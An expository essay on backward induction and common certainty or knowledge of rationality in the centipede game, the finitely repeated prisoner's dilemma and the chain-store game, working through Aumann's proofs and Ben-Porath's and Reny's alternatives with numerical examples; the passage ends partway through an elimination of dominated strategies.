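# Common certainty of rationality, defection in sequential games, and what surprising moves reveal

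## The question and the games in which it arises

Backward induction is a method of solving a game from its last move to its first. One finds the best choice for the player who moves last, takes that choice as given, finds the best choice for the player who moves just before, and so on to the opening move. Game theorists use the method mainly for games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. In some of these games, the solution has players defect at the first opportunity, even though they could all do well by cooperating for a while, because each expects the other to defect a little later. Economists, philosophers and logicians have argued for decades about whether rational players must behave this way. The answer depends largely on what the players believe about each other, and in particular on whether each is certain that the other is rational.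 It also depends on what a player should conclude when she sees a move that the reasoning had ruled out.

### The four-move centipede game

Ann and Bob take turns, and Ann moves first. Whoever has the turn either stops, which ends the game, or passes. There are at most four moves, with these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
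| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

The payoffs stand for everything a player cares about. If Ann also wanted Bob to do well, her numbers would be different.

The reasoning starts at move 4, where Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so he stops. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, since Bob would then stop, so she stops. At move 2, Bob gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, since Ann would then stop, so he stops too. At move 1, Ann gets 2 by stopping and 1 by passing, since Bob would stop at move 2. She therefore stops immediately, and the game ends with 2 for her and 1 for Bob. If both had passed throughout, Ann would have received 6 and Bob 5.

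No player faces a tie, so the method gives exactly one solution. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, used these payoffs for a whole family of such games, some of them much longer. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, define a centipede game by two conditions. At every move, the player does better by stopping than by passing and having the other stop next. At every move but the last, she does better still if both pass once and the game ends one step after that. In the four-move game, passing always loses the player 1 in the first comparison and gains her 2 in the second. The argument is just as strong in longer games. Kaneko and Ishikawa give a version with 100 moves in which the first player stops at once with 2, although passing throughout would give each player 202.

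The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the game as an example in a paper about price wars, *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). He thought that players can never anticipate each other's moves with certainty, and that they should treat an opponent's later choices as a risk, like the weather. He did not offer the game as a demonstration of what sensible people do.

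### Two older games with the same structure

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection is the better choice whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

Suppose the same two people play ten rounds, and both know the number of rounds and can see what happened in earlier ones. In round ten there is no future to protect, so both defect. In round nine they know this will happen whatever they do, so cooperating gains them nothing and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Each player collects 10 in total, whereas steady cooperation would have given each 30. Sugden (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning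 in Repeated Games*, traces the argument to *Games and Decisions*, the 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and remarks that theorists had widely accepted its formal validity ever since. The game is older than the textbook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

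Defecting is right in a single round, but it doesn't follow that defecting in every round is right. Suppose the other player will cooperate until she meets a defection and will defect from then on. Against her, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. The case for defecting from the start therefore rests on the belief that the other player has also worked back from the end.

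Reinhard Selten published the third game in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor decides, in turn, whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, he gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If he enters, the chain store can respond cooperatively, which gives both 2, or aggressively, which gives both 0. In the twentieth town, fighting would only cost the chain store money, so it cooperates and the competitor enters. Fighting in earlier towns can't change that, so the same reasoning applies to the nineteenth town and every town before it. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain store never fights and earns 40. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, points out that if the chain store fought the first seven entrants and thereby kept the next nine out, it would already have 45. Selten himself would have fought, and in a passage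 that Kaneko and Ishikawa quote, he reported that mathematically trained people accept the logic of the induction argument but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior."

### Strategies, paths and off-path positions

A strategy specifies a choice for every position at which a player might have to move. Ann moves at positions 1 and 3, so she has four strategies: stop or pass at the first, combined with stop or pass at the third. Bob also has four. The two players' strategies together determine a path, the sequence of moves that actually takes place. In the backward-induction solution, both players plan to stop whenever they have the turn, so the path consists of a single move, Ann's stop at position 1. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are off-path.

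Under this definition, Ann's strategy includes a choice at move 3 even if she plans to stop at move 1 and so will never reach it. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, call strategies "overdefined" for this reason and describe the reduced strategy, which drops any choice that the player's own earlier moves make irrelevant. Ann has only three reduced strategies: stop at once, pass and then stop, or pass twice.

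Reduced strategies are enough to determine how the game goes, but not to explain why Ann stops. Stopping at move 1 is a good choice for her only if Bob would stop at move 2, because if he would pass, she could pass too and take 4 at move 3. Whether Bob would stop depends on what he expects Ann to do at move 3. Ann therefore never has to follow the part of her strategy that covers move 3, but Bob's expectation of it gives him a reason to stop at move 2, which is her reason to stop at move 1.

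Backward induction also differs from the better-known Nash equilibrium in what it requires at off-path positions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by switching alone. In the four-move game, Ann stops at once in every Nash equilibrium where the players do not randomise. But in one of these equilibria, Bob's strategy is to stop at move 2 and pass at move 4, even though passing there would reduce his payoff by one unit. He loses nothing by this plan, because the game never reaches move 4. Backward induction excludes this strategy because it requires the best choice at every position, including those the game never reaches.

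### Rationality, knowledge and certainty

A player is rational if she chooses what gives her the highest expected payoff given her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) adopts this standard account. It quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that games need no special concept of rationality, because what other people will do is one more uncertain fact about the world, and a player has degrees of belief about it.

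Ann can be rational in this sense and still pass, if she thinks Bob is likely enough to pass next. Let *q* be the probability she assigns at move 3 to Bob passing at move 4. Stopping gives her 4. Passing gives her 6 if Bob passes and 3 if he stops, for an expected payoff of 3 + 3*q*, so she should pass if *q* is greater than one third. The same threshold applies to Bob at move 2 and to Ann at move 1, if each intends to stop at their next turn. Bob's choice at move 4 is the only one that doesn't depend on a belief about the other player.

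A doubt much smaller than one third can be enough if it affects the whole chain of reasoning. Rosenthal illustrated this with a rule under which people usually make the better choice, and do so more reliably when more is at stake. They choose it with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in expected payoff. Both players take the rule for granted. In the four-move game, Bob then stops at move 4 with probability 0.9. Passing at move 3 is therefore worth 3.3 to Ann, against 4 for stopping, so she stops with probability 0.78. Passing at move 2 is worth about 3.64 to Bob, against 4 for stopping, so he stops with probability of about 0.64. At move 1, passing is worth about 2.01 to Ann and stopping is worth 2. The margin is tiny and the rule is arbitrary, as Rosenthal more or less admitted, but in his own longer game the effect kept growing towards the opening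 move until the players were sure to pass. The interesting question is therefore what happens without this kind of doubt, and answering it requires care about what the absence of doubt means.

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, distinguish certainty, which is belief with probability 1, from knowledge, which in the formal models is certainty that cannot be false. The models represent a player's information by grouping together the states of the world that she cannot tell apart. She knows a proposition if it is true in every state of the group that contains the actual state, so whatever she knows is true. She is certain of a proposition if she gives probability 0 to the states in which it is false, even though one of those states might be the actual one.

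A woman is certain that the corner shop stays open until nine, because it always has. She arrives at eight, finds it shut, and easily changes her mind. She was certain that the shop was open, but she never knew it in the models' sense, because it was shut.

Common certainty of rationality means that all players are rational, all are certain of this, all are certain that all are certain of it, and so on without end. If *R* stands for "all players are rational" and *B* for "all players are certain that", it is the whole series *R*, *B*(*R*), *B*(*B*(*R*)), and so on. Common knowledge has the same form with knowledge in place of certainty. The four-move game needs only the first few steps:

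- Ann stops at move 3 if she is rational and certain that Bob will be rational at move 4.
- Bob stops at move 2 if he is rational and certain that Ann meets the condition for move 3.
- Ann stops at move 1 if she is rational and certain that Bob meets the condition for move 2.

Each extra move requires one more layer of certainty, and the 100-move version requires 99. Common certainty includes all of these layers. But the conditions for moves 2 and 3 concern what the players believe when they reach those moves, after one or more passes, and players who are certain of something at the start of the game may not still be certain of it later. Any statement about common certainty therefore has to specify the point in the game at which it holds.

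### The puzzle

Suppose the argument for stopping is correct, but Ann passes anyway. Bob must now move at a position he was certain would not occur. According to the argument, he stops at move 2 because Ann, who is rational and certain that he is rational, would stop at move 3. But if Ann fitted that description and expected Bob to reason this way, she would have stopped at move 1, so at least one of these assumptions about her is false. For Dekel and Gul, the difficulty is that the argument assumes Bob is still certain that Ann is rational after she makes a move which that certainty had helped to rule out.

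Bob's best move depends on which assumption he gives up. He might conclude that Ann does not respond to her payoffs in the ordinary way. If he then thinks it more than one third likely that she will pass again at move 3, he should pass too, planning to stop at move 4 for a payoff of 6. Or he might conclude that she is perfectly rational and merely expected him to pass. In that case she plans to stop at move 3, and he should stop now. The rules and payoffs do not determine which conclusion he ought to draw. If Ann can foresee that a pass would lead Bob to the first conclusion, passing gives her 4 and stopping gives her 2, so her pass may have been rational after all.

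Rosenthal raised the problem in 1981 with a different small game, in which the second player gets to move only if the first has departed from every Nash equilibrium. The second player must then decide whether to ignore this evidence or allow for the possibility that the first player will act against her own interest again. Rosenthal thought it hopeless to answer sensibly without information that the description of the game leaves out. Most later authors have been less pessimistic, but they disagree about the answer.

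Aumann holds that if rationality is common knowledge at the start of play, Ann must stop at move 1. He means knowledge in the strict sense, not just belief with probability 1. A second view, based on results by Philip Reny and Elchanan Ben-Porath, is that players who start out only certain of each other's rationality, without knowing it in this sense, can lose that certainty after a surprise, so a rational Ann may pass. A third group, including Kreps and Wilson in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), attributes cooperation to a small doubt about the other player's payoffs, which gives even a rational player a reason to build a reputation early in the game.

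## The view that common knowledge of rationality forces defection

The mathematician Robert Aumann is the best-known defender of the view that Ann must stop at move 1. He published a proof for a large class of games in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), assuming that players would choose rationally at every position, including those they never reach. Critics focused on that assumption. In his 1998 paper, he showed that for the centipede game it is enough to assume rationality at the positions actually reached. Both proofs use the same model of knowledge.

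### States, knowledge and a weak standard of rationality

Each state in the model specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player's information is a partition of the states into groups. She cannot tell apart states in the same group, and she knows whatever is true throughout the group containing the actual state. Aumann assumes that players know their own strategies, so a player's strategy is the same throughout each of her groups.

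One model of the four-move game has two states, *S* and *P*. In both, Ann plans to pass at moves 1 and 3, and Bob plans to pass at move 2. At move 4, Bob plans to stop in *S* and to pass in *P*. Bob knows which state is actual because he knows his own plan. Ann cannot tell the states apart, so she knows that Bob will pass at move 2 but doesn't know what he will do at move 4.

Aumann's standard of rationality is weak. A player is rational at a position unless she knows that some other strategy would give her more from that position on. At move 3, passing gives Ann 3 in *S* and 6 in *P*, while stopping gives her 4 in either. She doesn't know that stopping is better, so she may rationally pass, even if she thinks *S* is a thousand times more likely than *P*. A player who maximises her expected payoff would pass only if she gave *P* a probability above one third. Such a player also meets Aumann's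 standard, so a theorem that assumes only that standard applies to her too.

If the actual state is *S*, both players are rational by this standard, yet they pass until move 4, where Bob stops and collects 6. But their rationality is not common knowledge. In *P* Bob is irrational, because he knows that stopping at move 4 would give him 6 instead of 5. Ann cannot rule out *P*, so she doesn't even know that Bob is rational.

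### The proof from the last move

The 1995 theorem covers finite games of perfect information without ties. If the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of such a game, every player's strategy is the one that backward induction gives. "Rationality" here is substantive rationality: each player meets the weak standard at every position where she might have to move. Apt and Simon set out the proof in full. In the four-move game it has four steps, which apply to any state where rationality is common knowledge:

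- **Move 4.** If Bob planned to pass, he would know that stopping gives him 6 instead of 5, and he would not be rational at this position. So he plans to stop.
- **Move 3.** When something is common knowledge, each player knows that it is. The conclusion about move 4 therefore holds in every state that Ann cannot rule out, and she knows that Bob would stop there. If she planned to pass, she would know that stopping gives her 4 instead of 3. So she plans to stop.
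- **Move 2.** Bob knows, for the same reason, that Ann would stop at move 3, so he plans to stop.
- **Move 1.** Ann knows that Bob would stop at move 2, so she stops.

The steps for moves 4, 3 and 2 all require substantive rationality. Play ends at move 1, so nobody makes the later choices, and material rationality does not restrict them. Under that weaker assumption, Bob could plan to pass at move 4 and still be rational, so the proof would fail at its first step.

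Aumann judges Bob's plan for move 2 by what Bob knows at the start of the game. Bob never has to explain a pass by Ann, because Ann never passes in any state that satisfies the assumption. This approach was the main point of contention. The economist Ken Binmore had argued since 1987 that rational players need not keep to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation, and Aumann replied to him in 1996. Stalnaker argued that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern traced Stalnaker's disagreement with Aumann to their different readings of the phrase "if the player were to reach this position".

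Common knowledge of rationality is consistent within the model, though other critics thought that the assumption contradicted itself. Apt and Simon give the simplest example, a model with a single state in which everyone follows backward induction. Everyone is rational in that state, and because it is the only one, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Such a model exists for every game that the theorem covers.

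The condition about ties is a real restriction. It requires that, from any position where a player moves, no two endings still possible give her the same payoff. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, describes a game in which player 1 sends player 2 to one of two positions. At each, player 2 gets the same payoff whichever way she goes, but her choice decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0. Rationality doesn't determine her choice, so player 1 can't reason backward from it. Changing one of player 2's payoffs slightly would break the tie at that position, but whether the payoff was raised or lowered would then decide whether player 1 gets 1 or 0 there.

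Selten's chain-store game also has ties in this sense, since a competitor who stays out gets 1 whatever happens in later towns. The four-step argument still works there because a player's two options never tie when the player compares them.

### The proof from the last position reached

Common knowledge of material rationality does not guarantee the backward induction outcome in every game. Suppose Ann can take 2 and end the game, or hand the move to Bob. Bob then chooses between an outcome that gives Ann 3 and himself 1, and an outcome that gives both of them nothing. Under backward induction, Ann hands over the move and Bob chooses the first outcome. But suppose Bob plans to choose the second, and Ann knows this, so she takes the 2. Bob's plan is foolish, but he is still materially rational because he never has to carry it out. In a model with only this one state, it is common knowledge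 that both players are materially rational.

Aumann proved in 1998 that Ann stops at move 1 of the centipede game, however long the game is, if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at the positions they reach.

To prove this, consider all the states in which material rationality is common knowledge, and find the latest position that play reaches in any of them. Suppose it is move 3. Then in some state Ann stops at move 3, and in none of them does play get as far as move 4. Now consider Bob at move 2 in that state:

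1. He knows that material rationality is common knowledge, so he knows that play will not reach move 4.
2. He knows that he himself is about to pass.
3. He therefore knows that Ann will stop at move 3, which leaves him with 3.
4. He also knows that he could have 4 by stopping now.

He passes anyway, so he is irrational at a position that play has reached. This contradicts the assumption, so move 3 cannot be the latest position.

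Move 4 cannot be the latest position reached either. Bob, being rational, would stop there, so Ann would have passed at move 3 knowing that she would get 3 instead of 4, which would be irrational. The same reasoning rules out move 2, because Ann would have passed at move 1 knowing that Bob would stop and leave her with 1 instead of 2. That leaves only move 1, so Ann stops there.

The 1995 proof depends on what would happen after each position, whereas here Aumann reasons from what happened before it. If some position is the last that play can reach, the player who moved just before it should already have stopped. The argument works because stopping brings a fixed payoff, which Bob can compare with what he is about to get without considering what anyone would do off the path. In the two-move game, by contrast, the value of Ann's alternative to taking 2 depends on what Bob would do at a position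 that play never reaches, and material rationality does not restrict his choice there.

### Why the time of the choice matters

In step 3 Bob uses the fact that play has reached move 2, which he may not have known when the game began. Aumann therefore judges a player's rationality by what she knows when she moves, although the common knowledge in his theorem is held at the start. He considers the two compatible because players can know at the start that each of them, if her turn comes, will choose rationally given what she knows by then.

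He showed with an example why the theorem needs this. Remove Bob's option to pass at move 4, so that a pass by Ann at move 3 ends the game with 3 for her and 6 for him. The model has three states:

| State | Ann at move 1 | Bob at move 2 | Ann at move 3 | How the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | passes | passes | stops | Ann stops at move 3 |
| β | stops | would pass | would pass | Ann stops at move 1 |
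| γ | stops | would stop | would pass | Ann stops at move 1 |

At the start, Ann can tell α from the other two states but cannot tell β from γ. Bob can tell γ from the others but cannot tell α from β.

Suppose the actual state is α, and we judge Bob by what he knows at the start. In α, stopping at move 2 would give him 4 and passing gives him 3. In β, Ann would pass at move 3, so passing at move 2 would give him 6. Since he cannot rule out β, he doesn't know that stopping is better, and he counts as rational. Ann's choice to pass in α is also rational by this test, because she knows that Bob will pass and that she will get 4. In β and γ she stops, which is reasonable because Bob might stop at move 2. Every choice the players actually make in the three states meets the test, so material rationality in this sense is common knowledge, even though both players pass in α.

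When play reaches move 2, Bob sees that Ann has passed, which she does only in α. He therefore knows that she will stop at move 3 and that passing will give him 1 less than stopping. Given what he knows at this point, passing is irrational, so the counterexample no longer works.

Samet (2014), in *On the Dispensable Role of Time in Games of Perfect Information*, explains that the faulty definition requires Bob to be rational at move 2 only if play gets there, but then counts him as rational because of his payoff in β, where play does not get there. Samet also shows how to describe Bob's knowledge at move 2 in terms of his knowledge at the start. If play reaches move 2, Bob knows there that stopping is better exactly when he knew at the start that stopping is better if play reaches move 2. In α he does know this at the start, because α is the only one of the two states he considers possible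 in which play reaches move 2.

The 1995 theorem avoids this difficulty because it requires rationality at every position, known as substantive rationality. Under this requirement, the test based on what players know at the start is easier to pass, so a theorem that assumes only that test also covers players who pass the harder one.

Both of Aumann's proofs depend on knowledge in the strict sense. If Bob knows something in this sense, he still knows it after Ann passes, whereas a player who was merely certain of it could lose that certainty. Aumann's 1998 theorem also holds when "rational" means maximising expected payoff, but he warns that it still requires common knowledge in the strict sense. Ben-Porath replaces knowledge with certainty and gets different results.

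Samet considers players who maximise expected payoff and give positive probability to every state they cannot rule out. For them, material rationality means choosing, before the game starts, the strategy with the highest expected payoff, with no further test at later moves. But the positive-probability condition also means that a player is certain of something only if she knows it, so she can never be certain of anything false.

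### Knowledge about later moves only

Common knowledge of rationality includes much that the 1995 proof never uses. Bob at move 4, for example, needs no opinion about Ann. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, worked out how much of it is necessary. Their condition is forward knowledge of rationality, which concerns only the positions still to come. Let *R*₁ mean that Ann's choice at move 1 is rational, *R*₂ that Bob's choice at move 2 is rational, and so on. For the four-move game the condition builds up from the end:

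- *Q*₄: *R*₄ holds.
- *Q*₃: *R*₃ holds, and Ann knows *Q*₄.
- *Q*₂: *R*₂ holds, and Bob knows *Q*₃.
- *Q*₁: *R*₁ holds, and Ann knows *Q*₂.

*Q*₁, forward knowledge of rationality for the whole game, implies that every player follows backward induction. The proof is nearly the same as Aumann's.

Balkenborg and Winter treat rationality as a property of single decisions, so a player can be rational at one position and irrational at another. If Ann passes at move 1 although she knows *Q*₂, *R*₁ is false, but *Q*₂ may still be true, and in that case Bob stops. His knowledge about move 3 does not conflict with what he saw at move 1. Balkenborg and Winter suspect that the contradictions other authors found in common knowledge of rationality come from what players are supposed to know about past moves. Their condition avoids these contradictions, but it assumes that Bob still trusts Ann's choice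 at move 3 after her choice at move 1, without giving him a reason to.

They also prove that the condition is necessary, in the sense that certain other conditions imply it. If a condition refers only to who is rational and who knows what, and it guarantees backward induction in every game with the same order of moves, then it implies forward knowledge of rationality. To show this, they keep the states, the groups and the pattern of who is rational where, but change the payoffs and choices so that the players follow backward induction only in the states where forward knowledge holds. The other condition holds in the same states as before, since nothing it refers to has changed. If it held in a state without forward knowledge, the players in that state would not follow backward induction, so the condition would not guarantee it.

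The phrase "every game with the same order of moves" matters because weaker assumptions can be enough in a single game. If the first player has a move that is best for her whatever happens later, backward induction follows from both players being rational, even if neither knows anything about the other.

The result also makes a pass by Ann more informative, because an observer can conclude that she either did not choose rationally at move 1 or did not know *Q*₂. An observer would learn much less from a failure of common knowledge, which might mean only that Bob was unsure whether Ann was rational at move 1, and his doubt would give her no reason to pass. Balkenborg and Winter add that the players don't need common knowledge of the payoffs either, since forward knowledge of both payoffs and rationality is enough.

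### Strong belief in place of knowledge

Aumann returned to the subject with Itai Arieli in *The Logic of Backward Induction* (2013), replacing knowledge with strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they keep believing it for as long as the observed moves do not contradict it. Unlike knowledge, a strong belief can be false. Arieli and Aumann credit the major advance to Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, who showed in 2002 that an outcome is consistent with common strong belief in the maximisation of expected payoff exactly when it is the backward-induction outcome. Arieli and Aumann wanted a weaker standard of rationality and a proof that was easier to follow.

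The published version, *The logic of backward induction* (2015), covers games in which each player moves only once. A player is rational if she never takes an action while believing with probability 1 that another action would give her more. In these games, an outcome is consistent with common strong belief in rationality if and only if it is a backward-induction outcome. This result covers only the outcome, whereas the 1995 theorem also determines the players' plans for positions they never reach.

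Restricting each player to one move removes a difficulty that Ann and Bob face. If four different people held the four positions of the centipede game and the first passed, the second might decide that she was irrational, but she would not move again, and her behaviour would be no evidence about the third person. Ann moves at both 1 and 3, so her pass at 1 may be evidence about her choice at 3. Arieli and Aumann extend their result to players who move several times, on the condition that a player's choices at different positions are independent of each other, as if separate agents made them. Under that condition, Bob cannot infer anything about move 3 from what Ann did at move 1. The theorem does not settle whether he should accept the condition for a single person with a single plan.

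### When the players lack this knowledge

Aumann's theorems are conditional on common knowledge of rationality. He does not claim that real players have it, or that people who pass in a centipede game have made an error. Balkenborg and Winter stress that even their weaker condition is demanding, because it requires a chain of knowledge as long as the game.

They also recall Aumann's own 1992 point that a small lack of common knowledge can lead to a very different outcome. For example, in state *S* of the model with states *S* and *P*, the only gap in the chain is that Ann does not know whether Bob will stop at move 4, and by Aumann's weak standard this is enough to let both pass.

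The theorems also don't imply that a player who lacks the knowledge they assume should stop. Such a player has to consider what the other is likely to do, and may do better by passing.

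## The view that certainty at the start leaves cooperation possible

In the late 1980s several economists and philosophers pointed out that the case for stopping at move 1 is weaker if Bob is certain only at the start that Ann is rational, because her pass may then change his mind.

### What Ann's pass does to Bob's certainty

In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) argues that in one particular game, a player can rationally depart from backward induction even if rationality is common belief at the beginning, provided it does not stay common belief throughout. He then shows that rationality cannot stay common belief throughout every play of that game. According to the handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory*, the same is true of centipede games.

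In the four-move game, common certainty of rationality fails as soon as Ann passes at move 1. To see why, suppose that it still held when Bob came to move:

1. Bob is rational, so he would stop at move 4, and Ann is certain of this.
2. Ann is rational and she passed, so she must have thought that Bob might pass at move 2. Otherwise she would have expected 1 from passing and taken 2 instead. If Bob does pass, she isn't surprised, so she remains certain that he would stop at move 4. She will therefore stop at move 3.
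3. Bob is certain of all this, so he stops at move 2.
4. Ann is certain that he will. She learned nothing from her own move, so she was already certain of it when she passed. But then she chose 1 over 2, and she is not rational after all.

Bob therefore has to give something up. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, describes three theories that he might adopt. With the payoffs of the four-move game they work out as follows:

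- **Ann is irrational.** She stops or passes at random, with probability one half each. Passing at move 2 is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 to Bob, against 4 for stopping, so he should pass.
- **Ann is rational but thinks that Bob moves at random.** She expects 4.5 from passing at move 3 and 4 from stopping, so she will pass again. Bob should pass now and collect 6 at move 4.
- **Ann is rational and thinks that Bob is rational, but expects him to conclude that she moves at random.** She passed because she expects him to pass, and she plans to stop at move 3. Bob should stop now.

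In each of these theories, Ann is irrational, or she thinks Bob is, or she thinks that Bob thinks she is. Ben-Porath points out that this is no coincidence, because Reny had shown that any explanation of the pass must include something of this kind. He also thinks it is hard to argue that one theory is clearly more plausible than the others.

### Inconsistent assumptions and assumptions that lapse

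In *Backward induction in games*, Rabinowicz (2000) reports that critics such as Reny, Binmore, Bicchieri, Pettit and Sugden found the assumptions behind backward induction "quite implausible, if not incoherent". Implausibility and incoherence are different complaints with different consequences.

Bicchieri (1988), in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, makes the more serious one. She argues that common knowledge of rationality makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point where a player has to move. In her view, backward induction needs only a finite number of levels of knowledge, proportional to the length of the game, and inconsistencies appear when there are more.

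The four-move game shows how an extra level of knowledge can create a contradiction. By backward induction, Bob stops at move 2 if he knows that Ann will be rational at move 3 and that she knows he will be rational at move 4. He can still know both after she passes, because he can suppose that she is rational but did not realise how much he knew about her, and so did not expect him to stop. But if he also knows that Ann knew all this about him, then he knows that she expected him to stop. A rational Ann who expected that would have taken her 2, so her pass contradicts what he knows.

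Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, made the other complaint, about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The induction requires the players to believe that they will still be rational in later rounds, whatever happens before then, and Pettit and Sugden argue that nothing justifies this belief. Suppose that in the ten-round game Ann expects Bob to defect in round one. If she cooperates, she gets 0 instead of 1. But Bob did not expect her to cooperate, so he may wonder what kind of player she is. If that leads him to cooperate in even one later round, she can defect in that round and get 5 instead of 1.

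*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies with a weaker assumption. The players need not believe that they will be rational later, as long as they don't believe that they will be irrational. The paper concludes from this that two initially rational players would decide always to defect. But players who don't believe at the start that they will be irrational may come to believe it after a surprise. Ann still has to ask what Bob would think if she cooperated, and it isn't obvious that she can work this out from the weaker assumption.

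The complaint about inconsistency applies only to a theory that requires common knowledge of rationality at every position, including positions the theory rules out. Assuming common knowledge of rationality at the start of the game is consistent, as Apt and Simon's one-state model shows. A contradiction appears when someone supposes that Ann passes but keeps every earlier assumption about her. Dekel and Gul think many paradoxes of rationality arise in this way, when an analyst concludes from some assumptions how a player will behave, then imagines the player behaving differently while still treating the conclusion as true.

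They mention an extreme case by the economist Giacomo Bonanno, in which rationality turns out to be impossible for one person making one choice. A man must take one of two envelopes, one containing 100 dollars and the other empty. The formal rule of rationality is that he does not take an envelope if taking it brings him less than taking the other would, so he does not take the empty one. But in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so it is true that if he takes the empty envelope, he gets at least 1,000 dollars. The rule now forbids him to take the 100 dollars as well. The flaw is obviously in the formula, and a proof that rationality is inconsistent in a longer game may have a similar one.

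Reny and Ben-Porath do not need the assumptions to be inconsistent. They need only the possibility that common certainty lapses after the first move.

### Ben-Porath's model of changing beliefs

Ben-Porath's model gives each player a type. A type consists of a strategy and a set of beliefs about the other player's type, one for every position in the game. A rational type meets three conditions:

- At every position, the player gives probability 1 to types that could have led the game there.
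- The player updates beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.
- The strategy is the best choice at every position, given the beliefs held there.

Suppose that at the start Bob gives probability 1/2 to Ann stopping at move 1 and 1/2 to her passing once and then stopping at move 3. If she passes, he must become certain that she will stop at move 3, because that was the only passing plan he had allowed for. Suppose instead that he was certain she would stop at move 1. He then gave her pass probability 0, and Bayes' rule does not define how to update on such an event. If she passes, he may adopt any new belief about a player who passes at move 1. He must then update that belief by Bayes' rule until something else happens that he gave probability 0.

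Rationality is commonly certain at a position if the players' actual types are rational, as are all the types they consider possible at that position, all the types that those types consider possible there, and so on.

Five types are enough to show how cooperation can begin. They are based on a similar set for a three-move game in *Epistemic game theory*. The number in each type's name is the move at which it intends to stop, except for A0, which never stops.

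| Type | Plan | Certain at the start that the other is | Certain after an unexpected pass that the other is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Ann stops at moves 1 and 3 | B2 | B4 |
| A3 | Ann passes at move 1 and stops at move 3 | B4 | (Bob's pass is expected) |
| A0 | Ann passes at moves 1 and 3 | B4 | (Bob's pass is expected) |
| B2 | Bob stops at moves 2 and 4 | A1 | A3 |
| B4 | Bob passes at move 2 and stops at move 4 | A1 | A0 |

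A0 is irrational. She is certain that Bob will stop at move 4, yet she passes at move 3 and gets 3 instead of 4. The other four types are rational:

- A1 expects 1 from passing at move 1 and gets 2 by stopping. If Bob did pass, she would expect him to stop at move 4, so she would stop at move 3.
- A3 expects Bob to pass at move 2. Passing and then stopping at move 3 gives her 4, which is better than the 2 she can have now.
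- B2 takes an Ann who passes for A3, who will stop at move 3. He gets 4 by stopping at move 2 and would get 3 by passing.
- B4 takes an Ann who passes for A0, who will pass again. He gets 4 by stopping at move 2 and expects 6 by waiting until move 4.

If Ann passes twice, both of Bob's types stop at move 4, where 6 is better than 5 whatever they think of her.

Suppose the actual types are A3 and B4. A3 is certain that Bob is B4, B4 is certain that Ann is A1, A1 is certain that Bob is B2, and B2 is certain that Ann is A1. A0 is not among these types, so there is common certainty of rationality at the start. Yet Ann passes, Bob passes, and Ann stops at move 3, which gives her 4 and Bob 3. By the time Bob moves, he is certain that Ann is irrational. He is wrong, and he ends up with 1 less than the 4 he could have had by stopping.

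If Bob strongly believed in Ann's rationality, he could not make B4's inference, because A3 is a rational player who passes. But common certainty at the start restricts only the players' initial beliefs, so Bob can still make it.

### Which endings remain possible

Ben-Porath's main theorem identifies every outcome that can occur when there is common certainty of rationality at the start of the game. Deleting strategies in two stages yields these outcomes. The theorem applies to games of perfect information in which no two endings give any player the same payoff.

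A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy, or a random mixture of others, never does worse and sometimes does better. It is strictly dominated if the alternative does better in every case. The rule is to delete all weakly dominated strategies once, then keep deleting strictly dominated strategies until none are left. The outcomes that the remaining strategies can produce are exactly those consistent with common certainty of rationality at the start.

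Here are the reduced strategies of the four-move game, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob stops at move 2 | Bob passes, then stops at move 4 | Bob always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Ann passes, then stops at move 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Ann always passes | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 6, 5 |

Bob's plan to always pass is eliminated first because it is the only weakly dominated strategy at this stage. It gives him the same payoff as passing once and stopping at move 4, except when Ann also always passes. Then he gets 5 instead of 6.

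Ann's plan to always pass is eliminated next. If Bob stops at move 2, it now gives her 1, and if he stops at move 4, it gives her 3. If she instead stops at move 1 with probability one quarter and at move 3 with probability three quarters, she expects 1.25 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. The mixture is better in both cases, so always passing is strictly dominated.

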